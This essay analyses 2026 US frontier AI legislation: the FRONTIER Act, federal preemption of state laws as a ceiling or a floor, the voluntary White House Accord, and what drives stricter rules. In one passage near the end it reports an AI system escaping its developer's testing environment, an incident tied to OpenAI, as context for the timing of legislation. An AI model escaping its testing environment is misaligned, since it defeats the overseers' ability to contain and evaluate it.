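The federal draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would have gone further than Illinois. It would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, compared with SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation. The draft would also have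 moved CAISI out of NIST and made it a regulator with $100 million a year, ten times its 2026 funding.

The draft would also have let the Commerce Department set a "minimum quality" for safety frameworks. Bullock thinks this would fix a weakness in SB 53, under which Elon Musk's xAI could comply by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. But he also found that a company might have been able to satisfy the draft's audit rules by hiring an auditor and opening its records, without acting on the findings.

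Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the safety provisions on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. According to Crowell & Moring, it also gives the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". SB 53 gives no official a comparable power.

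An optimist could see that power as the escalation to worry about, since a nervous official might use it against a harmless model. But the administration had already used export law to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model in June. Bullock argues that without a statute, officials will keep improvising like this, with no due process for the company. An optimist might prefer a power with a written test to one without. The June decision also shows that a government can take a drastic measure without passing a modest one first.

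### Ceilings and floors

A modest federal law that preempts state laws can take the place of stronger rules, even if voters still want them. The June draft's three-year freeze applied to state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in Roll Call that this would turn the current floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling.

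Bullock expects courts applying the clause to judge a state law by its effect rather than its wording. He cites a Supreme Court case in which California had restricted the sale of meat from mistreated pigs. The court struck down the restriction because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state rule about chatbots for children if companies could comply only by training their models differently.

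More importantly, Bullock thought the freeze could lock in a framework designed for the models of 2026, even though later models may need stricter rules. For that reason, he judged the draft worse than no law, although he considered its safety provisions the best yet proposed.

The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower and blocks new state duties in only three areas. According to Broadband Breakfast, it does not affect general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors or state purchasing. Bullock now called the act the best AI safety bill yet introduced anywhere, while noting remaining flaws. AVERI wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, because otherwise there could be a period with neither.

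Trahan's November 19 rewrite replaces this ceiling with a floor. Lau and colleagues report that it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

Under a federal minimum, states could add to the federal duties but not go below them. A state could therefore weaken its own rules, as Colorado did, but only down to that minimum. Congress could still lower the minimum.

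It may also be hard to tell which laws are stronger. Suppose federal law required two audits a year by a private firm, and a state required one a year by a public auditor. The state's audits would be less frequent but perhaps more independent, and somebody would have to decide whether that made its law "more protective". It won't be clear who would decide until Trahan publishes the full text.

An expiry date could ease the optimists' fear, as a floor eases the pessimists'. The June draft's audit and transparency duties would have lapsed after three years along with the freeze, unless Congress renewed them. A law could keep the expiry date and replace the freeze with a floor. Optimists then wouldn't need a majority to repeal duties that had proved pointless. But pessimists could lose useful duties because Congress was too divided to renew them. Congress has been too slow to pass even a popular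 bill on DNA screening.

Trahan's rewrite will be hard to pass. The Democrats' new Senate majority is four seats short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted for it. Fiefia and Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, both doubt that a comprehensive federal law will pass within a year.

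### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that such an agreement may well serve as a substitute, because it includes most leading American developers. It offers something like Illinois's audits but has no penalty for skipping them.

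So far, the accord hasn't stopped members of Congress from proposing stricter laws. Trahan strengthened her bill seven weeks later, and more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new caucus on AI safety. But Democrats had won an election in between, which could have raised interest in regulation enough to offset any small drop the accord caused.

A survey could test this more directly by copying the design of the carbon tax experiments. One group would answer a question about mandatory audits without reading anything first. A second would first read about the accord, and a third would also learn that it is unenforceable. If the climate results hold for AI, support should be lower in the second group than in the other two.

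The accord could also lead to stronger rules, as voluntary safety frameworks did when SB 53 made them compulsory. A company that already pays an auditor has less reason to oppose a law requiring one, and some reason to want its rivals held to the same law.

### Earlier rules or the year's incidents

The federal bills owe much of their content to the states. Bullock finds that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. State laws also gave industry and its allies in Congress a reason to want a federal law. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill partly as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

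State laws explain the timing less well. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that she supported the bill because of the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April. Her reason was a demonstrated capability, and no accident had yet drawn comparable attention.

The Hugging Face incident came too late to explain most of the tightening. When the FRONTIER Act appeared, one of its sponsors, Erin Houchin, mentioned an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week". But OpenAI had disclosed its role only two days earlier, when work on the revision had been under way for nearly seven weeks. Illinois's audit bill was already waiting for the governor's signature in June. The incident better explains what followed, such as OpenAI's request that California extend SB 53 to models in training. Even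 that request depended on California having already passed a modest law.

Most likely, earlier rules influenced what legislators wrote, while new capabilities and incidents influenced when they acted. The 2027 state legislative sessions should provide better evidence. If modest rules lead to stronger ones, California and New York should tighten their requirements more than politically similar states that had no frontier AI law when the incidents happened. Both groups would tighten theirs about equally if incidents alone were responsible.

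Utah never passed a transparency law, so if it now requires audits, a modest law of its own can't have been a necessary first step. Its legislators might still be copying Illinois, in which case another state's law would be the stepping stone. If states kept tightening their laws in 2027 without any serious incidents or startling new models, that would be clearer evidence that earlier rules lead to stronger ones.
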